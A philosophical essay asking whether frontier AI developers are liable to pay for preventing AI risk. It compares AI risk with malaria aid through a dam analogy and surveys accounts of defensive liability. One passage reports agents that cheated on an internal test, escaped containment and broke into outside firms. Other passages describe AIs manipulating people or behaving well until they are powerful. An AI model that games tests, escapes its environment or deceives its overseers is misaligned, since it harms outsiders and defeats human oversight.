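# Should AI Developers Bear the Cost of Preventing the Risks They Impose? Liability, Cost-Shifting and the Comparison with Aid

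## The argument and the comparison behind it

Aid to the global poor, such as mosquito nets for countries where malaria kills children, competes for donors with work to prevent a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence. Discussion of how to choose between them usually focuses on how large the dangers are and how far a donation can reduce them, but the choice can also depend on who created the danger. Malaria is a natural danger, while identifiable companies build the AI systems that worry people. If those companies owe the cost of making their systems safe, and others can get them to pay it, reducing the danger from AI may take less of a donor's money than reducing a natural danger of the same size.

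Suppose two villages each have 500 inhabitants and a 2 percent chance this year of a flood that would kill everyone. The first is beside a river that rises after heavy rain. The second is below a dam whose owner is filling the reservoir past the level his engineers consider safe. He has read their warnings, but more water gives him more electricity to sell. A $1 million embankment would protect the first village. The owner could protect the second by lowering the water, which would cost him $1 million in lost sales.

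Few people would think that the second village, or a charity, ought to compensate the owner for those sales. An outsider who wants to help at the dam therefore pays only for whatever makes the owner act, perhaps a lawyer and an independent engineer's report, whereas at the river she must pay for the embankment or find others who will. If making the owner act costs $100,000 and is sure to work, her money goes ten times as far at the dam. If it has only a one-in-ten chance of working, her money does no more good there, on average, than at the river.

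The $1 million in each village is the *prevention cost*, the total cost of the precautions, whoever pays. The $100,000 is the *campaign cost*, what bystanders spend to get someone else to pay. A *bystander* is someone, such as a donor or a citizen, who could help prevent the risk but neither poses it nor has special responsibility for it.

### The premises

Applied to AI, the reasoning runs as follows:

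1. Those who culpably impose a wrongful risk on others are liable to bear the cost of preventing it.
2. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, culpably impose such a risk.
3. Bystanders can make those developers pay.
4. So each unit of AI risk averted costs bystanders less than a unit of comparable natural harm.
5. Costs that fall on liable people count for less than costs that fall on others.

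Therefore the reduction of AI risk gains ground against aid.

A person is morally *liable* to a harm or cost when others may impose it on him without wronging him, though he would normally have a right against it. Legal liability means being answerable in court, and it can differ from moral liability, since a court may order a blameless person to pay and may be unable to make a guilty one pay. A risk is *wrongful* when the person who imposes it has no adequate justification. That person is *culpable* when he deserves blame, given what he knew, intended or neglected. Philosophers disagree about whether liability requires blame.

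Step 4 follows from premise 3 only if the prevention costs are similar and the campaign is cheap enough and likely enough to work. The conclusion also depends on how AI safety work compares with aid. If malaria nets did fifty times as much good per dollar as AI safety work before considering who should pay, a tenfold saving would still leave nets ahead.

The dam example stipulates that the owner is reckless, but premise 2 has to be shown. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, forecasts major benefits from these systems as well as serious risks, and notes that several companies already test models for dangerous capabilities and install safeguards against misuse. On the other side, the law professor Gabriel Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind have all signed a public statement calling extinction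 from AI a risk that deserves global priority. Their signatures show that they know of the danger, like an owner who has read the engineers' report, but not whether they are doing too little about it.

### Cost-effectiveness and expected value

*Cost-effectiveness* is the amount of good that a given sum of money does, such as the number of deaths it averts. Since nobody knows in advance which child a net will save, or whether a feared catastrophe would have happened anyway, people who compare cost-effectiveness usually work with *expected value*. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Each village has a 0.02 probability of losing 500 lives, which makes ten expected deaths. The embankment therefore costs $100,000 for each expected death averted, compared with $10,000 for a campaign that is sure to succeed. A "unit of risk" in step 4 can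 be read as one expected death.

Not everyone accepts adding up risks this way. Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF* (AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that provides nets) describes a case in which Amy has a 50 percent chance of dying within the hour and 200 other people each have a 1 percent chance. A rescuer can remove either Amy's risk or the risks to the other 200. Helping the 200 has the higher expected value, because it prevents two expected deaths rather than half of one. But contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong when one cannot justify it to others, compares claims person by person, which means the rescuer should probably help Amy.

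Cutting the chance of human extinction by one in ten thousand would save some 800,000 expected lives among the eight billion people alive, but it would improve each person's odds by only one in ten thousand. A bed net given to a child in a malarial region can matter far more to that child. Rethink Priorities concludes that contractualists should generally prefer bed nets to work on extinction risk, but it makes an exception for AI if the probability of extinction is high enough and a donor can change it enough. It doubts that most people's estimates meet those conditions.

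If developers pay for the precautions, a donor's dollar reduces each living person's risk by more. This strengthens the case for AI work even for someone who refuses to add up many people's small claims. The case may still fall short, since a tiny improvement can remain tiny even when multiplied by ten.

### Frontier AI and the harms people fear

Frontier AI refers to the most advanced general-purpose AI, so the models it includes change as the technology improves. In July, the advocacy group Future of Life Institute (2026) published a model bill that defines frontier models as those that are capable across several cognitive domains, took more than 10²⁶ FLOPs (single arithmetic operations) to train, and are powerful enough to cause catastrophic harm. The bill would place liability on the few companies that train or control such models, such as OpenAI and Meta, and not on university researchers,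 startups or end users.

Premise 3 is easier to support when few parties would have to pay. The dam has one owner and frontier AI has a handful of developers, while campaigners against malaria have nobody they could charge for it. But the bill's definition of a frontier developer already includes the power to cause catastrophe, so the fact that a company meets it can't be used as evidence that the company's models are dangerous.

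The feared harms are broadly of two kinds. In *misuse*, a person turns a model to a harmful end. Weil mentions a user who bypasses a model's guardrails to run a huge internet scam and, at the catastrophic end, a model that helps someone build a bioweapon or shut down a city's power grid. In *loss of control*, the system pursues something that neither its makers nor its users intended. Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial, struggles to recruit volunteers honestly and manipulates people into taking part. That system's behaviour reveals the problem while the damage is still limited. A more capable system might behave well until it could do much greater harm.

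Loss of control is no longer wholly hypothetical. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which agents running on OpenAI's models, trying to cheat on an internal test, escaped its closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and at least one other firm. Slabe is arguing for criminal penalties, and the break-in was far from a catastrophe, but the systems did act against outsiders in ways nobody had asked for.

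It has also begun to put premise 3 into practice. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident. The request is an early step, still far from making a company pay for precautions.

### Two routes to the conclusion

The premises contain two lines of reasoning that are easy to confuse. The *budget route* uses only premise 3 and step 4. If $100,000 of campaigning moves $1 million of someone else's money into precautions, the bystander has bought protection cheaply, whether or not the owner is guilty. Suppose the owner inherited a sound dam that an earthquake weakened last month, and he has done nothing wrong. The law may still oblige him to lower the water. An outsider who pays lawyers to enforce that law saves the same ten expected lives at the same cost.

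The budget route needs a reason to leave the owner's $1 million out of the calculation. A plausible one is that he would otherwise have spent it on ordinary business, whereas the outsider would have spent her money on saving lives elsewhere. Causes without a wrongdoer can use this route too, since a campaigner who persuades a rich government to buy more malaria nets is also using other people's money. So the route favours AI risk over aid only if campaigns aimed at developers do more good per dollar than the best campaigns for aid. That depends on politics and law, not on the ethics of liability.

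The *moral route* adds premises 1, 2 and 5, and it matters to anyone who counts costs regardless of who bears them. Counted in full, the dam option costs $1.1 million ($1 million for the owner when the water is lowered and $100,000 for the campaign), while the embankment costs $1 million. The moral route applies a *liability discount*, a weight between 0 and 1 for costs that fall on a liable person, where 1 means that they count in full. With a weight of 0.5, the owner's loss counts as $500,000 and the dam option comes to $600,000. Any weight below 0.9 makes the dam option the better buy.

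The moral route can also succeed when the bystander saves nothing. Suppose helping either village would cost her $100,000. At the river, she would dig a channel that protects the village but ruins $1 million worth of an innocent farmer's crops. At the dam, she would make the owner lower the water and lose $1 million in sales. Her own costs give her no reason to prefer one village to the other. But if a loss matters less when it falls on a reckless owner than when it falls on the farmer, she has a reason to start with the dam. She still needs some way to put the cost on the owner, so the moral route relies partly on premise 3.

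### A claim the argument does not need

Some people would go to the dam first for a different reason. They think failing to prevent a wrong is worse than failing to prevent an equal misfortune, so 500 deaths caused by a reckless owner would be worse than 500 deaths caused by a river. Neither route relies on this view. The two floods are equally bad on either route, and the difference is in the cost of stopping them.

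That is fortunate, because the claim is hard to establish. Segev's *Should We Prevent Deontological Wrongdoing?* considers a man who is about to kill one person to save five, by pushing that person in front of a runaway trolley. A bystander could stop the man by slipping him a drink that puts him to sleep. People who think the push is wrong tend to think the bystander should do this. Yet the standard explanations of why the push is wrong, such as that it does harm or intends harm, do not imply that it is wrong for the bystander to do nothing. Segev finds no such puzzle when the wrong also has bad consequences. That it is better for a person to live is a reason not to kill him, and equally a reason to prevent the killing. The dam is one of these ordinary cases, since the reason to protect the second village, like the first, is the 500 people who live there.

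Rethink Priorities argues against the stronger view that claims of justice always outrank claims of need. In its example, Bill has maliciously broken Ann's window and can either repair it or save a stranger from an agonising death. He should save the stranger, even though he owes Ann the repair. The example refutes the stronger view, but not the milder view that a wrong is somewhat worse than an equal misfortune, because a broken window is a far smaller harm than an agonising death. Someone who holds the milder view has an extra reason to prioritise AI risk, beyond any that the five premises supply.

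### Where the pieces come from

No single published work appears to set out the whole argument. The comparison with aid comes from effective altruism, which Crisp and Pummer describe in *Effective Justice* as a movement that encourages people to do as much good as they can with limited resources. Effective altruists usually rely on expected value and cost per life saved, and have less often considered who ought to pay for a danger.

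Tort theory, the study of civil wrongs and their remedies, supplies much of premises 2 and 3. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, cites the legal theorist George Fletcher's principle that people who create risks out of proportion to those their victims create should be liable for the harm even if they were careful. This fits the dam well, since the villagers impose no comparable risk on the owner, and it may fit AI developers too. Under American law, according to Lawfare, a company owes a duty of reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan expects tort law to be the main way frontier AI is governed until regulation catches up. But lawsuits mostly settle who pays after an injury. The argument about priorities requires someone to pay beforehand, and as Weil notes, nobody would be left to sue after an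 extinction.

Soares (2023) takes up that difficulty in the nearest precursor, *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI*. He compares AI companies to a neighbour whose factory fills the air with lead dust. Even a strict libertarian, he argues, can demand that the neighbour pay for the damage, and if the damage might be everyone's death, each person at risk must be paid in advance. He does not expect any society to manage this and favours an internationally enforced halt to AI development instead. His proposal would charge developers for the risk itself, whereas under premise 1 they would pay for the precautions that reduce it.

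The price of the risk can differ enormously from the price of precautions. One commenter on the essay took a forecast of a 0.38 percent chance of an AI apocalypse before 2100, valued the world at twenty years of its economic output, and arrived at about $100 billion a year. The commenter also called the proposal underspecified. Soares agreed, and replied that his point was the principle that risking what belongs to others, without the means to cover the loss, is an indirect form of theft. Billing for precautions avoids having to put a price on the world, but someone must still judge, before any disaster, whether the risk is real.

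Other commenters saw that judgement as the problem. One objected that the scheme would punish people for harm they are only expected to cause, and would give lawmakers discretion they could easily abuse. Another commenter made a separate argument for acting before the harm, based on self-defence. Someone who sees a fist coming may grab the arm before it lands, and someone who learns that a neighbour is planning to poison him need not wait for the poison. Philosophers who write on self-defence and *other-defence*, which means defending another person, have spent decades working out when such action is permissible and against whom. Premises 1 and 5 draw on their work.

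## What makes a person liable to bear harm to stop a threat

Someone who grabs an arm to stop a punch does not wrong the puncher, even if she sprains his wrist. But she would wrong a passer-by if she dragged them into the path of the punch. Philosophers say that the puncher is liable to harm and the passer-by is not, but they disagree about why.

How much an outsider has to prove about the dam owner depends on what makes a person liable. If only blameworthy people are liable, she must show that he knew better. If choosing to run a dangerous dam is enough, she need not look into his state of mind. Most philosophers who work on the question write about killing and injury, and it is a separate question whether their conclusions hold for financial costs.

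### Liability, desert, consent and the lesser evil

The legal philosopher Tadros, in *Causation, Culpability and Liability*, adds an amount of harm and a purpose to the definition of liability. On his account, others do not wrong a liable person if they knowingly harm her up to a certain degree, without her consent, to avert a certain threat.

The woman may therefore sprain the puncher's wrist, but she may not kill him, and she may not sprain it next week for amusement. *Response to Blumenson* (Tadros 2015) uses a promise to illustrate how liability is tied to a purpose. Someone who has promised to deliver a television must bear the cost of the drive, but the customer may not make him drive over for some other reason. Similarly, an owner who is liable to lose $1 million so that the reservoir goes down is not liable to lose that sum so that the village gets a theatre.

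Liability differs from desert. McMahan (2005), in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, points out that if someone deserves to die, there is a reason to kill him even when nobody needs to die, but there is no such reason if he is merely liable. Suppose an engineer finds a free way to make the dam safe at its present level. People who think the owner deserves to suffer for his recklessness still have a reason to cost him money, but his liability no longer gives them one. Quong also gives desert no role in defensive harm, which he distinguishes from punishment. Gardner and Tanguay-Renaud (2011), in *Desert and Avoidability in Self-Defense*, reply that McMahan's reasons for excluding desert are not decisive.

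Consent also differs from liability. In *Duty and Liability*, Tadros does not call a boxer liable to be punched, because the punches would wrong him if he had not agreed to them.

Sometimes it is right to harm people who are not liable. An army fighting a just war might bomb a munitions plant even though the blast will kill some civilians. If destroying the plant matters enough, the bombing may be the lesser evil. But the civilians have kept their rights, so the army wrongs them by overriding those rights, even if it acts rightly.

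Which of these justifications applies affects whether the person harmed is owed compensation. Ferzan (2012), in *Culpable Aggression*, argues that when an attacker is liable, the defender owes him no compensation and outsiders may help only the defender. Suppose everyone agrees that the water must be lowered to save 500 people. If the owner is liable, he bears the $1 million loss. If he isn't, the villagers may still be justified in forcing him to lower it, but he may have a claim to compensation. Tadros doubts that liability and compensation are always linked in this way.

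Even if a person is liable to a harm, inflicting it can still be wrong. In *Killing in War*, which Tadros summarises, McMahan separates *narrow proportionality*, which compares the harm to the liable person with the harm he threatens, from *wide proportionality*, which accounts for harm to everyone else. Lowering the water might impose a fair loss on the owner but still be wrong if it cut the power to a hospital.

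Many writers describe a liable person as someone who has forfeited a right. Tadros accepts the description but thinks it explains nothing, since it only restates that harming him does not wrong him. Oliver (2018), in *Liability and Culpability*, prefers to treat a liability as a reason to give less weight to the liable person's interests. This helps explain why an innocent person may kill five murderous attackers to save her own life, although five deaths are usually worse than one. It also comes close to premise 5, which gives less weight to costs that fall on liable people. On the forfeiture view, premise 5 needs a separate argument, because taking $1 million from the owner might be as bad a result as any other loss of $1 million even if it does not wrong him.

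### Rights, responsibility and blame

On Judith Jarvis Thomson's *rights account*, as McMahan sets it out, a person is liable to defensive harm if he will otherwise violate a right serious enough to make that harm proportionate. Suppose a man's car breaks down at night near where his identical twin, a notorious murderer, is hiding after escaping from prison. Unaware of the escape, the man knocks at a house for help. The resident reasonably mistakes him for the murderer and lunges at him with a knife. Most people think the visitor may kill the resident if there is no other way to survive. Thomson can explain this, since the resident is about to violate the visitor's right not to be killed.

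Thomson's account also covers people who do nothing. In one case, a villain pushes a man off a cliff toward a woman who cannot move because her leg is in traction. The falling man will kill her, though her body will break his fall. She can save herself only by raising a sunshade that will impale him. Thomson thinks he is liable, since whether a right is violated depends on what happens to the victim, not on whether anyone is at fault. Critics answer that a falling boulder can't violate a right, and that the man has no more control over his fall than a boulder has. McMahan (2018) holds that such a person forfeits no rights, and that killing him isn't the lesser evil either, unless perhaps he was about to die anyway.

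McMahan's own *responsibility account* makes a person liable if he is morally responsible, through action that lacks an objective justification, for a threat of unjust harm. In his best-known example, a conscientious driver looks after his car and drives carefully, but a freak event sends it towards a pedestrian, who can save herself only by blowing up the car with him in it. The driver is blameless, but he chose to drive a heavy machine for his own ends, knowing that this carried a tiny risk to other people. Someone has to bear the harm, and McMahan thinks it fairer that the driver should. McMahan admits that the moral difference between the two is slight. If the pedestrian could save her life in a way that left them both with minor injuries, she might have to do that instead of killing the driver.

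A person is liable only if the risk was foreseeable. Suppose a villain has rigged a stranger's phone so that his next call will set off a bomb tied to a hostage. The stranger would kill the hostage by a free and deliberate act, but McMahan thinks he is no more liable than the falling man, because phone calls don't normally endanger anyone. But being several steps away from the harm is not in itself a defence. McMahan imagines an official whose specious legal arguments allow interrogators to torture suspects. The official is liable even though someone else would do the torturing. This matters for companies whose AI models other people misuse.

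A good enough justification removes liability on this account. McMahan considers a pilot in a just war who is about to bomb a military target, knowing that the blast will also kill civilians in a neutral country. If the target is important enough, the pilot acts rightly and is not liable. The civilians may still shoot him down, because people may resist being wronged, but McMahan thinks outsiders should normally stay neutral. If the dam owner's reasons for the high water justified the danger, the villagers might be free to resist him while a charity was not.

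Ferzan rejects both theories and defends a *culpability account*. She holds an attacker liable if he intends to kill purposely, knowingly or recklessly, has no justification or excuse, and leaves the defender no other way to survive. He is also liable if, without justification or excuse, he purposely, knowingly or recklessly does something that he is aware may make the defender believe these conditions are met. Someone who points an empty gun at a stranger as a prank therefore has no complaint if the stranger shoots him.

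Neither the driver nor the frightened resident is liable on this account. McMahan points out that the account therefore implies that force against innocent people is never justified, only excused at best, even when they pose a real danger. Tadros also objects that Ferzan leaves out negligence, which is carelessness about a risk one has failed to notice. The dam owner is reckless because he has read his engineers' warnings. An owner who had never thought of having the dam inspected would be merely negligent, and Ferzan's conditions would not cover him.

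According to *Defensive Liability and the Moral Status Account* (Lang 2022), Quong instead holds attackers liable because they treat other people as if those people had no rights. The resident's evidence permits him to lunge only on the assumption that his visitor has lost the right not to be killed. The visitor still has that right, so the resident is liable, though blameless. On Quong's view the driver is not liable, because careful driving is permissible without any such assumption. The risk is tiny and everybody benefits from allowing it, and this reasoning takes the pedestrian's rights fully into account. Quong still thinks that the pedestrian may kill the driver, because people may give special weight to their own lives. A stranger who came to her aid could not so easily claim that permission.

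### Liability as an enforceable duty

Tadros thinks that these accounts recognize too few grounds for liability. In *The Ends of Harm* and *Duty and Liability*, he argues that a person is liable to a harm if he has an enforceable duty to bear it. One of his examples is the 50 percent income tax that Britain charged from 2010 on earnings above £150,000. If that tax was just, high earners were liable to pay it, even though they had forfeited nothing. They would have been liable even if the income had come as a surprise.

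Tadros's main example is a child drowning in a pond. Only one man can save her, and he will lose a finger if he does. Tadros supposes that a person must give up a finger to save a child but need not give up a foot. If the man refuses, a passer-by may push him in so that the child can clamber out. Tadros thinks the passer-by may also push him in if he is unconscious and so has not refused. The man did not create the danger, but he has no right to keep his finger if the child would die as a result.

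Suppose someone has an enforceable duty to do something that will harm him, and another person has the standing to enforce it. Then she can force him to do it without wronging him, provided she meets certain conditions, such as asking him first where she can. If she doesn't wrong him, he is liable to that harm.

On this *duty account*, liability has many sources because duties do. Tadros imagines a man who has given money for twenty years to a charity that turns out to be a front for criminals, who now plan to kill people. He had no reason to suspect them, but he has a stronger duty to help stop the killing than someone who gave nothing, and perhaps a stronger one still if the charity had employed and paid him. Many people similarly believe that countries that grew rich while warming the planet owe more towards solving climate change, even for emissions from before anyone knew of the harm.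 The owner whose sound dam an earthquake weakened last month has also done nothing wrong, but he has profited from the dam, which may strengthen his duty too.

A libertarian would reject the pond example. Robert Nozick, for instance, was far more sceptical than Tadros that anyone may force people to help strangers. Oliver objects instead that duties don't produce liabilities. He agrees that the two tend to be strong or weak together, but he thinks the same underlying considerations justify both. This disagreement matters little in the dam case, because a strong duty to lower the water would be good evidence of liability on either view.

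The duty account has a more awkward result for anyone who wants only wrongdoers to pay. Tadros argues that if a hired killer is about to shoot a man, the man may force an innocent bystander to help him, and he doesn't wrong her if this causes her a small injury. So bystanders are also liable up to a point, including the outsider at the dam. Not having caused the danger doesn't exempt her from paying, so she can only argue that the owner is liable for more and ought to pay first.

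### Why no single ground is enough

Tadros's *Two grounds of liability* (2021) tests two simple views of liability, one based only on responsibility for a threat and the other only on culpability for it. Tadros offers counterexamples to the claims that responsibility is necessary for liability and that it is sufficient, and to the same two claims about culpability.

Two men are wrongly trying to shoot someone dead, but one man's gun is unloaded. The victim can make both run away only by shooting the man with the unloaded gun in the leg. That man is not responsible for any danger, since his gun can't hurt anybody, but he is surely liable to more harm than an innocent onlooker. So a person can be liable to bear harm to stop a threat without being responsible for that threat.

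McMahan had already considered similar cases. If a man tries to kill you with an empty gun, it seems you may shoot him so that his body blocks a second gunman's line of fire. But suppose he has just found out that the gun is empty and has stopped trying, or that he made his attempt a month ago, or that he is a murderer who was never punished. McMahan could find no principled place to draw the line between the man still trying to kill you and people who are merely nasty. The same difficulty would arise if the reckless owner's dam turned out to be sound and a careful owner's dam was about to burst. Few people would make the first owner pay for the second dam merely because he had been reckless.

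Responsibility is not sufficient for liability either. Suppose a rescuer, at considerable cost to himself, puts an unconscious woman at some risk to save her from something worse. She would agree if she could, and whatever happens she will end up much better off than he does. If the rescue goes wrong, he knowingly took the risk that led to the new danger, but Tadros thinks he is not liable to avert it. McMahan has since made room for some cases of this kind. The exception would help an owner who had filled the reservoir at his own expense to save the village from drought, but not one who wants to sell more electricity.

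A person can be liable without being culpable. Keeping a dog is permissible despite the tiny chance that it will attack a neighbour, but if it does attack, the owner must bear burdens to protect the neighbour. Tadros regards this duty as part of having a dog. Culpability isn't sufficient for liability either, since a man who lies to his wife does not become liable to avert threats unrelated to the lie.

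The dog case is weaker evidence against Ferzan than it seems, because her conditions concern killing. She could agree that a blameless owner must let the dog bite him instead, while denying that a pedestrian may kill a blameless driver. Tadros doubts that the driver is liable to be killed. He thinks the driver is liable to some lesser harm, and that any harm beyond that needs a lesser-evil justification. If small burdens require less fault than large ones, it may be permissible to charge people for precautions even when it would be wrong to injure them.

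### Individual and selective liability

Tadros defines a person's *individual liability threshold* as the most harm that others may inflict on him to avert a given threat. When they can avert the threat only by harming him, they wrong him if the harm is above his threshold but not if it is below. An owner with a threshold of $5 million would have a complaint about a loss of $6 million but not about one of $1 million.

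Nobody can say exactly where such thresholds lie, but it is often easier to say which of two people ought to bear a harm. Suppose a harm within both Alice's and Betty's thresholds must fall on one of them, and Alice is more responsible for the threat. Harming Betty would then wrong her, although it would not if harming Alice were impossible. Alice is *selectively liable*, and if Betty is harmed anyway, Alice owes her compensation.

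The dam might have two owners, one of whom read the warnings and showed his partner a forged report that called the dam safe. Either could afford to lower the water, but the forger should pay. If he has left the country, the village may still be able to charge his partner, who can then claim the money back from the forger.

Tadros uses this comparison to test Quong's claim that the amount of harm a person is liable to bear depends on the right he threatens, not on his excuses. Quong imagines a man who is about to commit an assault after his friends have spiked his drink, and thinks the victim may use just as much force as if the man were sober. Tadros replies that people's intuitions about thresholds are too vague to settle this, and offers a case about two people instead.

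Xavier and Yolanda are each about to press a button, and if both do, a missile will kill five innocent people. Xavier hates the five. Yolanda is terrified because someone is holding a gun to her head and ordering her to press. A third party can prevent the launch only by harming one of them. Both threaten the same rights, so on Quong's view it seems the third party could flip a coin. Tadros thinks it obvious that the third party should harm Xavier.

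Quong might answer that Yolanda is justified in saving herself, or that Xavier is worse because he wants the five to die. Tadros changes the details to meet both replies. The woman now threatens only to cut off one of Yolanda's fingers, which could hardly justify killing five people. Xavier has nothing against the five but knows that they may die, and presses in return for £500. It still seems that the harm should fall on him. Christie, in *Mortal Mistakes*, also argues that Quong has no good reason to reject culpability. The case for letting excuses count looks strong, at least when the question is which of several people should bear the harm.

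A person's responsibility for a threat can also differ from their blame for it. Suppose two men race self-driving cars, with a risk to others so small that the race is permissible. One is eager to race, while the other agrees only because somebody has drugged him. When the race is about to set off a landslide that will kill a man in the valley, Tadros would stop it by shooting at the eager one's car. Neither racer is to blame, but the eager one is more responsible. In another case, two women are about to push a man off a bridge into the path of a trolley that will otherwise kill five people. One wants to save the five and regrets the killing, while the other hates the man. They are equally responsible, but Tadros would harm the one who hates him.

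He explains this by saying that people have especially strong reasons to stop their own moral faults from hurting others. This gives a culpable person a stronger duty to avert the threat, and so a weaker right not to be harmed in order to avert it. He does not think it is less bad when culpable people suffer. Someone who agrees with him can accept premise 1 and still reject premise 5.

Tadros notes that in a society with a division of labour, some professions would carry much more risk of liability than others if people had to bear the whole burden of their own wrongful choices. He thinks fairness sometimes requires others to share that burden. Dam engineers, for example, could reasonably ask why they should bear all of it for mistakes in work that everyone relies on.

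### Risks that may never become threats

In most of these cases the danger is already under way, since the car has swerved or the fingers are on the buttons. The dam, by contrast, has only a 2 percent chance of killing anyone this year. If it kills no one, the owner could say at the end of the year that there had been nothing to defend against.

If a careful car trip has a one in ten million chance of killing a pedestrian, it is wrong to kill the driver before he sets off, because that would do ten million times as much expected harm as it prevents. But a low probability does not always rule out defence. Suppose a man points a faulty gun, which fires once in every fifty tries, at a stranger and pulls the trigger for fun. It seems fair to break his wrist to stop him, although the gun is only as likely to fire as the dam is to burst. Every defender acts on probabilities, since any gun might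 jam. Oliver observes that most self-defence involves harming someone pre-emptively, which is awkward for theories that require the person harmed to have caused a threat already.

The rights account gives no clear answer about the dam. If it never bursts, the owner won't violate anyone's right not to be killed, so he is liable now only if the villagers also have a right not to face the risk. McMahan holds the driver responsible when the risks he took turn into harms, which suggests that liability normally begins when the car swerves. But he leaves open whether someone who means to kill in the future is already liable, and how likely the killing must be. Ferzan accepts that recklessness can be the state of mind that makes someone liable, but she still requires that the defender need to act to save herself or that the attacker has knowingly made it look that way. Her conditions don't settle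 what others may do about a reckless man whose potential victims are probably safe.

Oliver thinks people become culpable when they form an intention that shows too little concern for moral reasons, and that they can be liable without having caused a threat. A reckless owner could therefore be liable even if his dam holds. But Oliver warns that imposing a risk on others is different from assuming one, and that the idea that risk-takers make themselves liable is plausible only if we distinguish the two.

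On Quong's account, the owner's liability depends on whether his evidence permits the risk. If it does, he is not liable even after the dam bursts. If the risk is too great, he is already treating the villagers as if they lacked a right, which seems to be enough to make him liable. Tadros's account gives a similar answer before the flood but a different one after it. The reckless owner has a duty to lower the water today, so others may be able to enforce that duty now. The millionaires had no duty to cancel their race, because the risk was so small, but they became liable once the landslide was about to start.

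Some philosophers connect the two stages by permitting people to take a risk only if they are willing to bear the cost when it goes wrong. A careful driver, for example, may impose a small risk on pedestrians only on those terms. This condition works for a damaged fence, which the driver can repair, but less well for a danger that could kill 500 people, whom its owner could not compensate. Soares similarly complained that AI companies gamble with what they could never repay. If his complaint is sound, the owner's inability to cover the loss is a reason to make him pay for precautions beforehand.

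The table shows what each account requires of someone who imposes a risk. If an account allows a charge, the cost must also be necessary and proportionate.

| Account | What makes the person liable | Must he be to blame? | May others charge him while the harm is only possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights | He will otherwise violate a serious right, even by accident | No | Only if people have a right against the risk itself |
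| Responsibility | He chose a foreseeably risky act, without objective justification, and it now threatens unjust harm | No, but blame increases his liability | Unsettled, since the clear cases involve a threat under way |
| Culpability | He acts purposely, knowingly or recklessly, with no justification or excuse | Yes, and negligence is not enough | Only if the defender must act now, or he has culpably made it seem so |
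| Moral status | He treats others as if they lacked a right that they have | No | Apparently yes, if his evidence does not permit the risk |
| Enforceable duty | He has a duty to avert the harm, which may come from fault, responsibility, benefit or the ability to help | No, but blame strengthens the duty | Yes, if he already has an enforceable duty to reduce the risk |

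## From defensive harm to paying for prevention

The defenders in these accounts shoot and punch people and blow up cars, whereas the outsider at the dam only wants the owner to give up $1 million in sales, or to pay $1 million for an embankment, before anyone gets hurt. It isn't obvious that rules about defensive violence also apply to making someone bear a financial cost.

In *Defensive and Remedial Liability*, the legal philosopher Sandy Steel argues that they largely do. He claims that whatever makes an attacker liable to defensive force also makes a wrongdoer liable to the remedies of private law, as when a court sells a man's assets to pay someone he has injured. For example, if attackers are liable because they are about to violate a right, injurers are liable because they have violated one. His thesis implies that whichever account in the table is right about attackers should also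 be right, or nearly right, about people who owe damages, but it does not settle which account that is.

You can have a duty to pay without being liable to be forced to pay. Suppose a stranger lets you break his arm so that you can escape serious harm, although he has no duty to let you. Gratitude may require you to offer him compensation, but forced gratitude is worth little or nothing, so nobody may take the money from you against your will. The dam owner's critics therefore have to show more than that it would be decent of him to pay.

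### Before and after the harm

Some private law already allows defensive action. In England, a landowner may cut off branches of a neighbour's tree that overhang her land, even though they belong to the neighbour. She may do this to stop the nuisance, even if nobody has been injured.

Steel uses the example of a bag to move from defending property to recovering it. If a thief reaches for a woman's bag, she may grab his arm. If he has already snatched it and is running away, she may surely still use some force, such as tripping him so that he lands in a hedge. It would be strange if her justification for using force had changed in those few seconds, since the bag is hers in both cases.

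Compensation seems further from self-defence, because it comes after an injury that nobody can undo. Steel answers with two cases. In one, a man has injected a woman with a poison that has a 75 percent chance of killing her, and she can get the antidote only by breaking his arm. In the other, he is about to inject her, there is no antidote, and she can stop him only by breaking his arm. Breaking his arm helps to cure her in the first case and prevents the poisoning in the second, but it is hard to see why she should be allowed to do one and not the other.

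Damages often pay for prevention too. If a man shoots a woman in the leg and she will probably develop arthritis without expensive treatment, the damages include the cost of the treatment, even though the arthritis hasn't developed and might never do so. The embankment would also protect the village from a harm that might never happen, but the dam owner, unlike the gunman, hasn't hurt anyone.

Steel's two-boulder case suggests that this difference matters little. A man culpably rolls two boulders down a hill. One has injured a victim, who will survive only if she gets his kidney, and losing it would kill him. The other is about to hit a second victim, whom he can save by throwing himself in its path. Steel sees no reason to favour the person who is already injured. If he is right, a wrongdoer is not liable to bear more to remedy a harm he has done than he would have been liable to bear to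 prevent it.

In *The Priority of Respect over Repair*, the tort theorist Keating (2012) gives prevention an even stronger position, arguing that repairing a wrongful harm is only the next best way to comply with the duty not to cause it. Someone who has punched another man in the nose can no longer refrain from punching him, so he must do the closest thing left, which is to repair the harm. On this view, it would be odd if a court could make the dam owner pay for the victims' funerals but nobody could make him pay to prevent their deaths.

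The dam still differs from the boulders, because it will probably hold. Steel treats this as mainly a difference in evidence, since after a flood everyone knows that harm occurred, whereas beforehand there is only a probability of harm. He adds that a person may already do wrong by imposing an unjustified risk. But he doesn't say which risks are wrong to impose, and the accounts in the table disagree about that. His thesis helps to show that the owner could be liable to be billed if he is liable to anything, but it can't show that he is liable.

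### Taking someone's money

A punch in self-defence removes a threat, while a court that awards damages takes someone's resources and uses them. Many philosophers think it is worse to use a person than to harm him while removing a danger. For example, they would condemn pushing a man in front of a trolley to stop it, but might allow diverting the trolley onto a track where it will kill him.

This distinction separates the two ways of protecting the village. If the owner has to lower the water, he loses money only because the threat he poses ends. If he has to pay for an embankment, the villagers use his money, and their plan would fail if he had none.

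Steel replies by comparing the villagers' position with the one they would have been in if the wrongdoer had never acted. If the owner had kept the water at a safe level, they wouldn't need an embankment. They therefore gain nothing overall by making him pay for one, and do not use him in an objectionable way. This seems right for the village below the dam. It wouldn't justify charging him for the embankment at the other village, since the river would threaten those people even if he had never built anything.

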